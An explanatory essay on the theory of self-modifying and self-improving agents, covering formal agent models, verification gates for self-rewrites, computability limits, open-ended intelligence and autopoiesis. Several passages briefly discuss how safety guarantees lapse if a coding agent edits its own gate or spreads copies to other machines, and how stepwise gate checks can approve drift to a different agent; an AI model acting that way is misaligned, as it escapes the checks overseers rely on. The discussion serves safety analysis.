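# Open-ended self-improvement in agents and what formal models say about the safety of self-modifying systems

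## Agents, self-modification and formal guarantees

A self-modifying system is a program or machine that can change the rules governing its future actions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1966 about machines that might design more capable successors, and to algorithms published from 1987 on by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-wrote the survey. Programs built around language models now edit their own code, so this old theoretical subject has become practical.

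Two kinds of theory are relevant to self-improving agents. David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas use the term "open-ended intelligence" for the process by which agents, along with their boundaries and goals, come to exist. Mathematical models of self-modification start with an existing agent and describe what happens when it can rewrite itself. This raises the questions of whether anyone can define open-ended intelligence precisely enough to test claims about it, and what the models of self-modification establish about safety, given the assumptions they need.

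### The agent-environment model

In the standard model, time moves in steps. At step $t$ the agent picks an action $a_t$ and the environment responds with an observation $e_t$. The record so far, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots$, is the history. A policy is a rule that takes any possible history, including the many that will never happen, and returns the next action. Even a gigantic lookup table is a policy. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines an agent by its policy.

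The model treats time as a series of discrete steps, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) acknowledges looks a bit unnatural because time in the real world is continuous. The model also cleanly separates the agent from its environment. This is a bigger simplification, because real agents are part of the world they act on, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes.

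The agent usually does not know how its environment works. It has a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible next observation given the history and the latest action. Together, the belief and the policy determine the probability of every possible future.

At each step, a utility function gives the history so far a score, here a number between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, is the special case where each observation contains a reward and the utility is the latest reward. To score a whole future, Everitt and colleagues add up the scores of its steps with shrinking weights, $u_1 + \gamma u_2 + \gamma^2 u_3 + \dots$, where $u_t$ is the score at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means a stronger preference for the near term. Expected utility is the average of this sum over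 all futures, weighted by the probability the agent assigns to each. A policy is optimal if no other policy has higher expected utility.

Suppose a program fixes bugs, and its utility at each step is the share of that step's bug reports it closes. Under policy A, it uses its existing tools and closes half of the reports at every step. Under policy B, it spends the first two steps writing a debugger and closes none. With probability 0.8 the debugger is good and the program closes 80% of reports from then on; otherwise the debugger gets in the way and the program closes 30%. B's expected utility per step from step 3 onwards is therefore $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.7$. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the total discounted utility is $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$ for A and $0.9^2 \times 0.7/(1-0.9) = 5.67$ for B, so B is better. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the totals are 1 and 0.35, so A is better.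 The two cases differ only in the discount factor, and the better policy changes from A to B at about $\gamma = 0.845$.

Discounting also limits what optimality implies about safety. With $\gamma = 0.9$, no future can score above 10, and the steps from 51 onwards contribute at most about 0.05 to that score. A policy that leads to a total breakdown at step 51 can therefore be very nearly optimal.

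### A coding agent with a gate

The bug-fixing program can illustrate the rest of the theory if we treat it as a coding agent, which is a language model plus the software that lets it read a repository, edit files and run tests. Its own program is also a set of files, and we assume it may propose changes to those too. A separate procedure, the gate, checks each proposed rewrite. If the gate accepts, the new program takes over; if not, the old one carries on. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) treats the current agent and the proposed one as programs $p$ and $q$, and the gate as a function $V(p,q)$ that must always return either 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). In practice the gate might be a test suite, a reward model (a model trained to score outputs) or an automated reviewer.

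Systems of roughly this kind exist. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that implements new features in its own codebase. Each change produces a new agent, which the system scores on a coding benchmark before deciding whether to keep it.

Almost none of the code a coding agent edits is its own. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the software an agent works on from the reusable parts of the agent itself: its memory, skills, tools, control structure and model parameters. A patch that makes a customer's program faster doesn't change the agent. By the same test, AlphaEvolve, a system that searches over candidate algorithms, is solving a task rather than changing itself when it finds a better algorithm.

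### Learning, self-modification and self-improvement

Behaviour can change a good deal while the policy stays the same, which sounds like a contradiction until one works through a case.

Suppose the coding agent can start on a bug by reading the error trace (R) or writing a small failing test (W). It keeps an estimate of how well each method works, starting at 0.5 for both. After each attempt, it moves the estimate for the method it used halfway towards the result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It uses the method with the higher estimate and chooses R in a tie, so it begins with R. R fails, its estimate drops to 0.25, and the agent switches to W. W succeeds, which raises its estimate to 0.75, then fails twice, which lowers it to 0.375 and then 0.1875. W's estimate is now below R's 0.25, so the agent goes back to R.

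The agent has learned more than once, but all its choices follow from a rule it had at the start, which is to compute the estimates from the history and pick the option with the higher one. Anyone with a copy of the program could have written out beforehand a table of the agent's choice after every possible run of results. The table would list R for an empty history, W after a failure with R, and so on. In the formal sense, this table is the agent's policy, and none of its entries changed as the agent learned.

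Everitt and colleagues make the same point about Q-learning and SARSA, two textbook algorithms that estimate how good each action is in each situation and update the estimates as rewards come in. The map from situations to actions changes over time, but the map from histories to actions stays fixed.

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) describes a learning rule as a function that selects, for each history, one policy from a fixed set. For a neural network, each member of the set is one assignment of weights. Together, the rule and the set again form a single function from histories to actions. The paper also proves that, for any agent in any environment, there are infinitely many sets of policies that do not contain the agent itself but whose members it can be described as switching among. So whether a system is "searching" or "just following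 its policy" depends partly on how one describes it.

Self-modification can be hidden in the same way, by describing the coding agent, its rewrites, the gate and the computer that runs them all as one fixed function of the history. Everitt and colleagues make it explicit by enlarging the action. In their model of policy modification, each action has two parts, $a_t = (\check{a}_t, p_{t+1})$: an ordinary action on the world, and the name of the policy that will choose the next action. The action contains a name rather than the policy itself because there are always more policies than names for them. An agent that always names its present policy is non-modifying. The second part lets us ask whether the agent, when it weighs an action, predicts its future behaviour from the old policy or the new one. Whether later versions will still pursue the original goal, which is called goal preservation,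 depends heavily on the answer.

Self-modification is an action that changes the policy, goals or learning method the agent will use afterwards. In real software, the line between self-modification and learning is partly a matter of convention. If the coding agent saves a note that a fixed program consults later, that looks like learning, but if it saves a script that replaces part of its control loop, that looks like self-modification. Many cases fall in between, and the literature draws the line in different places. Ren and colleagues include in self-improvement updates to a model's parameters that the system itself brings about, some of which Everitt and colleagues would count as ordinary learning under a fixed policy. Yet Ren and colleagues' historical chapter classifies Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program as learning because its learning algorithm never changed.

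Self-modification counts as self-improvement only if it raises some stated measure of performance. One of Everitt and colleagues' examples of self-modification is a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. The damage changes the rover's future policy but does not improve it. Everitt and colleagues judge an agent by its original utility function, even if it has since adopted another. Otherwise, an agent could "improve" by adopting a utility function that gives everything the maximum score.

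For working systems, Zhou and colleagues ask for evidence that the updated agent does better on later tasks than the previous version. A change that persists in memory might record a useful strategy or a mistaken generalisation from one lucky fix, and success on the task that produced it is not enough to determine which.

An even stronger notion is recursive self-improvement, a term *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses for cases where a retained change affects how the next improvement is made. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine meets this definition only in part. *Hyperagents* (2026) notes that a fixed, handwritten step still generates the agent's instructions for self-improvement, although the agent can get better at carrying them out because rewriting itself is a coding task.

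### What a formal guarantee is

A formal guarantee is a proof that a certain conclusion holds if certain assumptions hold. The coding agent provides a very small example. Let $J(p)$ be the true quality of program $p$, by whatever standard we choose. Following Moser and colleagues, we call a gate sound if it accepts $q$ in place of $p$ only when $J(q) > J(p)$. If the agent's gate is sound, then after one or more accepted rewrites the agent is better than it was at the start, because each rewrite increased $J$.

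The one-line proof is correct but nearly useless by itself. It assumes that $J$ captures what people want from the agent and that someone can build a sound gate, and these are the hard parts. It also does not guarantee progress, since a gate that rejects every rewrite is sound. For progress, one would also want the gate to be complete, meaning that it accepts every rewrite that is an improvement.

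Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) state seven assumptions behind their guarantees in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. The first is that all data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, with the validation data independent of the training data. If the agent starts choosing training examples after seeing its validation results, without a statistical correction, the proof no longer gives a reason to believe the guarantees, though they may still hold.

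Impossibility theorems should be read with the same care. Moser and colleagues show that a certain kind of gate cannot work for every program, but such a gate could still work for a restricted class of rewrites.

### Computability and consistency

A procedure is computable if a machine can carry it out by following finite instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* recounts how several mathematicians, including Alan Turing with his imaginary machines, made this idea precise in the 1930s, and how their versions all turned out to be equivalent. A program may run forever on some inputs, but a total program halts with an answer on every input. A gate has to be total because a gate that never returns a verdict is useless.

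A yes-or-no question about infinitely many cases is decidable if a single program always halts with the correct answer, and undecidable if no program does. The classic undecidable question is whether a given program will ever halt. The Encyclopedia's example is a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops when it finds one. For over three centuries nobody knew whether it would stop, until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem and thereby showed that it never does.

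Turing argued by contradiction that no general method can decide whether a program halts. Suppose all programs are numbered and some total program $H$ could always tell whether program $n$ halts when it receives its own number as input. We could then use $H$ to build a program $D$ that, on input $n$, halts if program $n$ would run forever on $n$, and runs forever if program $n$ would halt. $D$ has a number too, say $d$. On input $d$, $D$ halts exactly when it does not halt, which is a contradiction, so $H$ cannot exist.

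Individual cases of an undecidable problem can still be decided, as Fermat's Last Theorem shows. The halting problem also becomes decidable under a time limit, because running a program for a million steps shows whether it halts within a million steps. But a time limit may not be enough for a gate that approves or rejects self-modifications, because a rewritten agent's real quality can depend on what it does over a run of any length.

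An agent can avoid testing altogether by accepting only rewrites that come with a mathematical proof of improvement. The proof has to be in some formal system, a set of axioms and rules of inference for which a machine can check whether a given text is a valid proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Consistency matters because an inconsistent system proves every statement in its language (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*). An agent that relied on an inconsistent system could find a valid proof of improvement for any rewrite, including one that deletes the agent.

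Kurt Gödel proved two theorems about consistent formal systems that contain a modest amount of arithmetic. The first is that every such system is incomplete, meaning it leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable (a different sense from the completeness of a logic gate). The second is that no such system can prove its own consistency. A different system may still prove it consistent, and mathematicians may have good reasons to believe that it is.

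Consistency is also not enough for a gate that relies on proofs, which needs a system whose theorems about programs are true. If we add to a consistent system of this kind the axiom that the original system is inconsistent, the enlarged system is still consistent by Gödel's second theorem, but it now proves something false.

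## Intelligence as a process that forms agents

The agent-environment model begins with an agent that already exists, an environment for it to act on and a utility function. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence from the same starting point. They compiled a large collection of existing definitions and condensed it into the statement that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

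They also gave the definition a mathematical form. The intelligence of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu},$$

where the sum runs over all computable environments $\mu$, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the policy can expect in $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that simulates $\mu$. Simple environments therefore count for more. A chess program earns a lot in a few environments and little in the rest, so its total is low. Nobody can calculate the total exactly, because $K$ is not computable, but anyone can estimate it by running an agent on a sample of tasks.

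Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, call the assumptions behind this definition reasonable and pragmatic. They object that the definition applies only to finished agents and leaves out the process that produces them, which they call open-ended intelligence.

### What the definition takes for granted

To score an agent, an evaluator has to know which signals are its observations and which are its actions. This requires a boundary between the agent and its environment, and sometimes that boundary doesn't exist at first. Slime mould cells, for example, live separately until food runs short, then gather into a body that moves as a unit. Weinbaum and Veitas argue that forming a boundary may itself be intelligent. A definition that scores agents misses this process because there is no agent to score until the boundary exists.

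The definition also takes the environment as given. In AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable environment and favours the simpler ones, learning means finding out more about an environment whose rules already exist. Weinbaum and Veitas object that this excludes agents who meet without knowing each other's goals and whose goals take shape as they interact. This objection goes too far, because each observation in the agent-environment model can depend on the whole history, so the environment can contain a second agent whose preferences shift in response to the first. But the model does treat the two agents unequally, since the evaluator scores only one and treats the other as part of the environment.

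Goals are the third thing given in advance. A goal defines a problem, and Weinbaum and Veitas hold that general intelligence starts earlier, when an agent finds or forms the problems it will solve. They reject a "universal goal" covering all possible goals as absurd, because any step towards one part of it would be a step away from another. That is a good argument against an agent that pursues every goal at once, but Legg and Hutter's sum adds up a policy's results from separate environments, each with its own rewards. The objection still applies in that the goal always comes from outside the process under study.

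Weinbaum and Veitas trace this to an old puzzle about whether experience or the subject of experience comes first. David Hume derived all knowledge from experience, which seems to require somebody to have the experience. Immanuel Kant gave the subject built-in categories such as space and time, but this leaves open where those came from. Weinbaum and Veitas follow the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who started from a field containing neither subjects nor objects and asked how both could form in it.

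### Individuation

The main idea in their answer is individuation, the process by which a distinct individual forms out of something not yet divided into individuals. The idea comes from Gilbert Simondon, another French philosopher. We normally explain how a thing came to exist by pointing to other things and a rule. Astronomers, for example, explain a planet by pointing to a star and a theory of planet formation. Simondon thought this left the origin of those other things and the rule unexplained. He also rejected the older view that a ready-made form shapes passive matter. As *Living Cognitive Society* (2016) explains, he held that form, matter, objects and their relations all take shape together.

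Simondon's simplest example is a crystal. A supersaturated solution contains more dissolved material than it can stably hold. It is metastable, meaning that it can sit unchanged for a long time but still has the potential to change. A tiny seed will make it crystallise, and each layer of molecules then serves as the template for the next. Simondon uses the term "transduction" for this layer-by-layer spread of structure.

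More generally, a structure $S$ allows certain operations $O$, and each operation produces a new structure that allows different ones: $S_1 \to O_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to \dots$. Weinbaum and Veitas compare this to a program that can edit its own code. The coding agent is an example, because each version of its program limits which rewrites it can propose, and each rewrite the gate accepts changes those limits.

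A crystal stops growing when the excess material runs out, but living things keep exchanging energy and matter with their surroundings, so some tension always remains and can drive further change. Weinbaum and Veitas illustrate this with an argument between two people. If the two agree on a point, their relationship gains some shared structure, and the remaining disagreements may lead to further agreement or end the relationship. Weinbaum and Veitas claim that nobody could deduce the outcome from the two starting positions, because the interaction determines it.

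Physicists often picture a metastable system as a ball in a landscape of valleys, where a hard enough push can move the ball from one valley to another. For Simondon, the landscape changes too, including the number of variables needed to describe it. This separates individuation from ordinary self-organisation and makes it hard to model, because a simulation normally needs a list of variables before it starts.

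### From coordination to goals

Weinbaum and Veitas apply these ideas to a population of differing components, which might be neurons, cells or people. By chance, some components affect each other more strongly than they affect the rest, which creates a faint, temporary boundary around them. The boundary lasts only if the interactions become habitual. Weinbaum and Veitas propose that components whose states are already correlated interact more often, and others less, much as connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons fire together. In a crowd of people who speak different languages, for instance, conversations between people with a common language continue and the others soon end.

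Components can also adjust their behaviour to suit each other. This can produce a stable pattern only if the influence is mutual, at least indirectly. Weinbaum and Veitas call it coordination when components affect each other in a non-random way yet remain distinct. A well-coordinated group can act as a single component of something larger, as cells do in an organism and organisms do in a society. Weinbaum and Veitas summarise open-ended intelligence as the process in which a population of differing, interacting agents reaches progressively higher levels of coordination.

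Weinbaum and Veitas also describe this process as sense-making, which means drawing the distinctions that make a world of objects and relations appear. The term comes from the enactive approach, a school of cognitive science that treats cognition as something an organism does in dealing with its environment. Enactivists attribute sense-making to systems that already maintain themselves. Food, for example, has meaning for a bacterium because the bacterium needs it to survive. Weinbaum and Veitas think that sense-making starts before there is an agent for whom things make sense, and that it can break up an existing identity as well as preserve one.

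They treat values in the same way. In a large market, different buyers and sellers may at first settle on very different prices for the same good, and the differences shrink as information spreads. On this view, a stable value, such as a market price or an agent's goal, results from individuation and need not exist at the start.

### A child's first two years

The developmental psychologist Jean Piaget divided development from birth to age two into six stages. In *Synthetic Cognitive Development*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2014) interpret these stages as a case of individuation. A baby with a rattle can illustrate them.

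At first the baby has only reflexes. It sucks whatever touches its lips and grips whatever touches its palm. These reflexes are the differing components, and none of them contains the goal of shaking a rattle. In the second stage the reflexes begin to work together and the baby repeats the combinations, such as bringing its hand to its mouth. In the third, its hand happens to knock the rattle, and it repeats the movement to bring back the noise. It is starting to distinguish its actions from their results.

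By the fourth stage the baby will push a cushion aside to get the rattle and will look for the rattle when it is out of sight. For the baby, the rattle is now an object that persists, getting it is a goal, and pushing the cushion aside is a separate means of reaching that goal. In the fifth stage the child experiments with new means, and in the sixth the child can imagine a new means before trying it.

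The boundary of the self also moves. Weinbaum and Veitas borrow the psychologist Robert Kegan's idea that what belongs to the subject at one stage becomes an object for it at the next. At first, a baby's hand grips automatically when an object touches the palm, and later the child can decide to grip. They link the tension behind such changes to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent pieces of knowledge. They suggest that development can go in several directions when dissonance is high and stays on a more predictable path when it is low.

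An evaluator who scored the newborn on getting hold of rattles would record zero and miss the process that was producing an agent able to want a rattle. But the newborn does not start from nothing. Weinbaum and Veitas themselves attribute the regular order of the stages partly to genes and to the steady influence of parents, peers and society. The baby's behaviour throughout the sequence also fits a learner with a fixed, inborn liking for interesting effects, whose policy, in the formal sense, never changes.

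### Staying the same while becoming something else

In *Open-Ended Motivations for AGIs, Humans and Beyond*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel restates the theory as two requirements. An open-ended intelligence must maintain its existence as an individual and be able to transform itself into something beyond what it currently is, all with limited resources and in unpredictable situations.

The two demands conflict. A system that protects all its present features cannot become very different, while one that changes radically may not survive as the same individual. Yet the demands also depend on each other, because in Goertzel's view radical transformation often requires a strong individual to drive it. He concludes that the combined goal is self-contradictory and proposes reasoning about it in a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every statement. In such a logic, "future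 me is the same as past me" can be both true and false.

The change of logic keeps the contradiction from justifying every action, but it does not determine what the agent should do. If a proposed rewrite both preserves the agent and fails to preserve it, the gate must still accept or reject the rewrite. Goertzel leaves how to steer such reasoning to future experiments.

A notion that Weinbaum and Veitas call fluid identity removes much of the paradox without a special logic. Suppose the coding agent consists of 100 modules and each accepted rewrite replaces two of them. Each version shares 98 modules with the one before it, so neighbouring versions look like the same agent with a small change. After 50 rewrites, the agent may share no modules with the original. There is no contradiction in this, because a series of small changes can add up to a large one. But it creates a safety problem,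 since a gate that only checks whether each version is close to the last could approve every step on the way to a completely different agent.

Goertzel also uses the theory to argue against the paperclip maximiser, Eliezer Yudkowsky's hypothetical superintelligence whose only goal is to cover the universe with paperclips. He says no open-ended intelligence would pursue that goal, because achieving it would destroy the system's own individuality. But he accepts that such a machine might be possible, and would class it with atom bombs as a rogue physical process. Classifying it this way does not make it less dangerous.

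An observer can often look back and identify a goal that an open-ended intelligence was implicitly pursuing, but Goertzel thinks it is generally impossible or infeasible to predict what goals it will appear to have after it transforms itself. Weinbaum and Veitas likewise call the products of open-ended intelligence inherently unpredictable, and therefore hard to put to use. This matters for safety because, if they are right, nobody could guarantee what goals a system that fully met their description would later have.

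### Measuring coordination

To test whether coordination grows, one has to measure it. A good measure should give low scores both to components that ignore each other and to components that move in lockstep. Weinbaum and Veitas propose to combine two quantities. The first is integration,

$$I(P) = \sum_i H(p_i) - H(P),$$

where $H(p_i)$ is the entropy of component $i$, a measure in bits of how uncertain its state is, and $H(P)$ is the entropy of the whole population. Integration is zero when the components are independent and grows as they become correlated. The second quantity is operational complexity, $OC(P)$, which is meant to capture how many distinct behaviours the whole system has. The intelligence of the process at time $t$ is then $\mathcal{F}(I_t(P), OC_t(P))$, but they do not specify the function $\mathcal{F}$.

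Their account of operational complexity also contradicts itself. They write that independent components have the highest operational complexity, which would be true if the term meant the entropy of the whole population. But their formula takes the mutual information between a group of components and the rest of the population (how much the state of one reveals about the other), averages it over all groups of the same size, and adds up the averages for sizes from one to half the population. Independent components have no mutual information, so their operational complexity is zero.

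The difference is easy to see with four components, each of which is on or off with equal probability:

| Arrangement | Integration | Entropy of the whole | Operational complexity by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Two pairs, identical within each pair | 2 | 2 | 2.33 |
| All four identical | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If operational complexity means the entropy of the whole, its sum with integration is always 4 in this example. Each determines the other, so the result depends entirely on the missing function $\mathcal{F}$. The formula works better because it ranks the two pairs highest, as one would hope. But it already balances independence against lockstep, which $\mathcal{F}$ was supposed to do, so it is unclear what integration adds.

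Weinbaum and Veitas also acknowledge that their measure cannot show whether influence runs both ways. For example, two clocks that follow the same radio signal are highly correlated even though neither affects the other. It also doesn't account for what signals mean, which matters a great deal when the components are people. They are not sure that individuation can be quantified in general, and say that open-ended intelligence "can never be spoken of clearly". They argue that this is no reason to stay silent, since babies learn to talk even though nothing they say at first is clear. However, babies eventually speak clearly, and other speakers can tell when they do.

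Goertzel also thinks the concept eludes any specific formalisation, but he sketches a partial one. An observer picks out a system $S(1)$ and then a chain $S(2), S(3), \dots$, regarding each system as a continuation of the one before. The chain's intelligence depends on the complexity of its environment and of its interactions with that environment. Two observers could pick out different chains, and Goertzel does not settle on a measure of complexity. The sketch also leaves out self-transformation, which is half of his definition, so a system that coped with a complex environment without ever transforming itself could still score highly.

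### Simondon's ideas as a program

The allagmatic method is an attempt to turn some of this philosophy into software. Christen (2024), in *System Metamodeling of Open-Ended Evolution Implemented with Self-Modifying Code*, bases it on Simondon and on Alfred North Whitehead, whose philosophy also centers on process. The method shows what a programmer has to add to Simondon's ideas to make them run as code, though it does not test Weinbaum and Veitas's theory.

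A system in this method consists of entities, each in one of a finite set of states $Q$. An entity's milieu is the list of $m$ other entities it is linked to. An update function $\phi: Q^{m+1} \to Q$ computes the entity's next state from its own state and the states of the entities in its milieu. An adaptation function $\psi$ can change both the links and the update rules. To model open-ended evolution, Christen runs both functions in every iteration, so states and connections evolve together. He also gives entities a limited lifetime, because an earlier model of evolution he builds on needed a rate of decay to keep it from freezing.

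Christen wrote a prototype of the self-modifying part in the programming language C#. It joins two to eight randomly chosen words of the language and tries to compile the result. If the code compiles, the program stores it as a building block for later attempts. Christen ran the program several times, with a million attempts per run. Most of the code was invalid, and the valid fragments included variable declarations, empty pairs of braces and combinations of the two. Complex code was unlikely because the program did not select for usefulness. The prototype shows that a program can generate, compile and reuse code as it runs, but this falls far short of forming an agent.

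The method also assumes much of what Weinbaum and Veitas wanted to explain. It starts with separate entities, a set of possible states and a target for adaptation. The program may later overwrite the links, the rules and even the target, but Christen proposes a general layer of the model that it cannot modify. He has a good reason for this. If a program could rewrite everything, including the concepts people use to describe it, they would find it very hard to understand what it was doing.

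### The case for keeping goals

A defender of Legg and Hutter's definition can reply that a theory with no fixed goal or boundary may make no testable claims. Weinbaum and Veitas attribute some intelligence, though usually a limited amount, to galaxies, rivers, weather systems and wars. They also describe every individual as the solution to a problem that we can infer only from the solution, so on their account no individual can fail to solve its problem.

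The theory also doesn't distinguish good coordination from bad. Weinbaum and Veitas note that a cancerous cell can be as stable as a healthy one. A tumour that recruits its own blood supply is also well coordinated. We need a goal, such as the patient's survival, to say that something has gone wrong. The same is true of a rewrite that makes the coding agent's parts work together more closely but leaves it worse at fixing bugs.

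The defender can add that a definition of intelligence need not explain where intelligent agents come from, just as a definition of speed need not explain how factories build cars. Researchers who want to study how agents form can draw the agent's boundary more widely and score the whole process. For example, they could treat a breeding population as one agent and measure how quickly it adapts to a new disease. The boundary and the goal only have to stay fixed during a test, and another evaluator can choose different ones.

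Weinbaum and Veitas concede part of this. They say the goal-based approach has a simple and reliable measure of success, describe their own theory as complementary to it, and list better measures and a working simulation among the remaining tasks. Some of their claims look testable. For example, if correlated components interact more often, clusters should last longer than in a similar population without that rule, and a simulation could test whether they do. A positive result would support a claim about self-organisation, but whether to call the process intelligent would still be a matter of definition.

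The defender has the better case on testability. The critique is more useful as a warning about the scope of formal guarantees. A proof about an agent with a certain boundary and goal applies only while the agent keeps both. If the coding agent starts handing work to copies of itself on other machines, or gains the ability to edit its own gate, the proof may no longer apply.

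## Where an agent ends and its environment begins

To tell whether a proof about an agent still applies, we have to know where the agent's boundary is. For the coding agent, an engineer can list the files that belong to it. A bacterium builds and repairs its own membrane, so its boundary doesn't depend on anyone listing its parts. Theories of living systems try to state exactly what this self-maintenance involves.

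### Autopoiesis

In 1972 the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word "autopoiesis", meaning self-production, for what a living cell does. The cell's chemical reactions produce molecules whose interactions keep those reactions going. Some of these molecules form the membrane, without which the others would drift apart and the reactions would stop. As *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (2026) explains, Maturana and Varela contrasted such systems with allopoietic machines, which produce something other than themselves, as a car factory produces cars.

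Maturana and Varela also distinguished a system's organisation, the relations that make it the kind of thing it is, from its structure, the actual parts at a given moment. A cell constantly replaces its molecules but lives as long as its organisation persists. This suggests an answer to the puzzle of the coding agent that shares no modules with the original after 50 small rewrites. It is the same agent if it has the same organisation, though somebody has to specify which relations are essential.

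The cognitive scientist Randall Beer drew the boundary between an agent and its environment for a very simple case, the glider in John Conway's Game of Life. The game is played on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, an off cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on. An on cell stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off. A glider is a pattern of five on cells that reappears every four steps, shifted by one cell diagonally. The rules don't mention gliders, so any boundary a glider has must come from the pattern itself.

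In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, Beer argues that the five on cells are only part of the glider, because they will change in the right way only if the other cells touching them are off. These 17 off cells form a kind of boundary, so the whole glider has 22 cells.

*Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) quotes two conditions that Beer tested the glider against. The closure condition requires a network of processes to produce the components that keep it going. The glider meets this condition because each update of its cells produces the arrangement that the next update needs. The boundary condition requires the network to also produce and maintain its boundary, which must help make the processes possible. The glider meets this too, since the updates produce the off cells that form its boundary, and the pattern would break up without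 them.

Beer then worked out how the surroundings can affect a glider. The 24 cells around it have $2^{24}$ (about 16.8 million) possible arrangements. A glider alternates between two shapes, the wedge and the rocket. With the rest of the grid empty, the wedge survives the next step in 72,440 of the arrangements and the rocket in 22,496, so over 99.5% are lethal for each shape. Some of the survivable arrangements have no effect, and others change the glider's direction. Of the 72,440 wedges that survive the first step, only 2,241 last more than ten steps.

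Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024), in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, derived the limits of the glider's survival from its organisation instead of trying every case. They wrote the organisation as a network of 352 processes, each a local application of the rules, with 5,912 links from processes to the processes they enable. Nothing in the glider depends on 32 of the processes, which only produce waste that it leaves behind. From the network alone, they recovered the glider's shape and the surroundings it can survive. When the next ring of 32 cells is also allowed to vary, they count only about 0.13% of gliders as surviving another step.

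In this toy world, "a system that maintains its own boundary" has an exact meaning, and one can calculate what would destroy such a system. *Biological Organisation and Viability* (Gaul, 2025) extends the method to automata with larger neighbourhoods and to one automaton that runs in continuous space.

However, many other things satisfy the definition. Beer found that a block, a two-by-two square of on cells that never changes, also meets both conditions. In a discussion on the website *The Observer*, Conor Doherty objects that a block has no equivalent of metabolism and is "more like a rock". *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* adopts the working hypothesis that all the persistent patterns left when a random grid settles down are autopoietic. A search program had already found 159,347 types of these patterns.

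The definition also leaves open when an individual persists. As Martin Biehl notes in his thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), Beer's method treats an entity as lost if something interrupts its closure, even if the closure then recovers. By that standard, a coding agent that crashes and restarts would be a new individual. Under one alternative Biehl considers, an individual persists as long as there is closure of any kind. But then a glider that turned into a block would still be the same individual.

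The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argues that autopoiesis distinguishes only survival from disintegration, whereas an organism can do better or worse. He would also require adaptivity, an organism's ability to regulate itself in relation to the limits of its survival. Beer replies that autopoiesis already allows for differences of degree, because each non-lethal encounter changes the glider's state and therefore what it can survive next. That is true, but a glider does nothing to avoid a lethal encounter.

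### Rosen's closure to efficient causation

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen studied self-production by asking what makes the components that carry out an organism's processes. Aristotle called whatever brings about a change the efficient cause of that change. In a cell, enzymes are the efficient causes of many reactions, and food provides the materials. Rosen held that organisms are "closed to efficient causation", meaning that they take in materials from outside but produce all their efficient causes themselves.

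*Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) gives the idea as three equations:

$$B = f(A), \qquad f = \Phi(B), \qquad \Phi = \beta(f).$$

Metabolism, $f$, turns materials $A$ into products $B$. Enzymes wear out, so a repair process $\Phi$ uses the products to remake $f$. The repair process wears out too, so a replication process $\beta$ remakes $\Phi$ from $f$. Something must also make $\beta$, which could lead to an infinite regress. Rosen avoided this by letting the products $B$ play the role of $\beta$, which closes the loop.

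A product $b$ can act as a process that maps each possible repair process $\Phi$ to a metabolism $\Phi(b)$. If different repair processes always give different metabolisms, this map has an inverse that recovers the repair process from the metabolism, and that inverse is the $\beta$ Rosen needs. But the inverse is not guaranteed to exist. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) concludes that, contrary to what Rosen suggested, $\beta$ does not follow from the rest of the design and has to be postulated.

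Rosen also claimed that no Turing machine could simulate a system closed in this way. According to *Closing the Loop* (2024), he reasoned that step-by-step models of computation cannot capture self-reference. In the equations, each process needs another to make it, so a step-by-step computation seems to have nowhere to begin. If Rosen was right, no program could produce itself the way a cell does.

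Chu and Ho (2006), in *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life*, concluded that the proof is wrong and that some of its central notions are ill defined. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, expressed the closure in the λ-calculus, a notation for computation in which functions can take other functions, or themselves, as inputs. They argue that this opens the way to simulating such systems.

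A much cruder example also shows that the equations are computable. Let $X$ be a function that returns itself whatever its input, which takes a line or two to write in many programming languages. If $B$, $f$ and $\Phi$ are all $X$, and $B$ also serves as $\beta$, then all three equations hold. The program runs but is obviously not alive, so the equations alone do not define life either.

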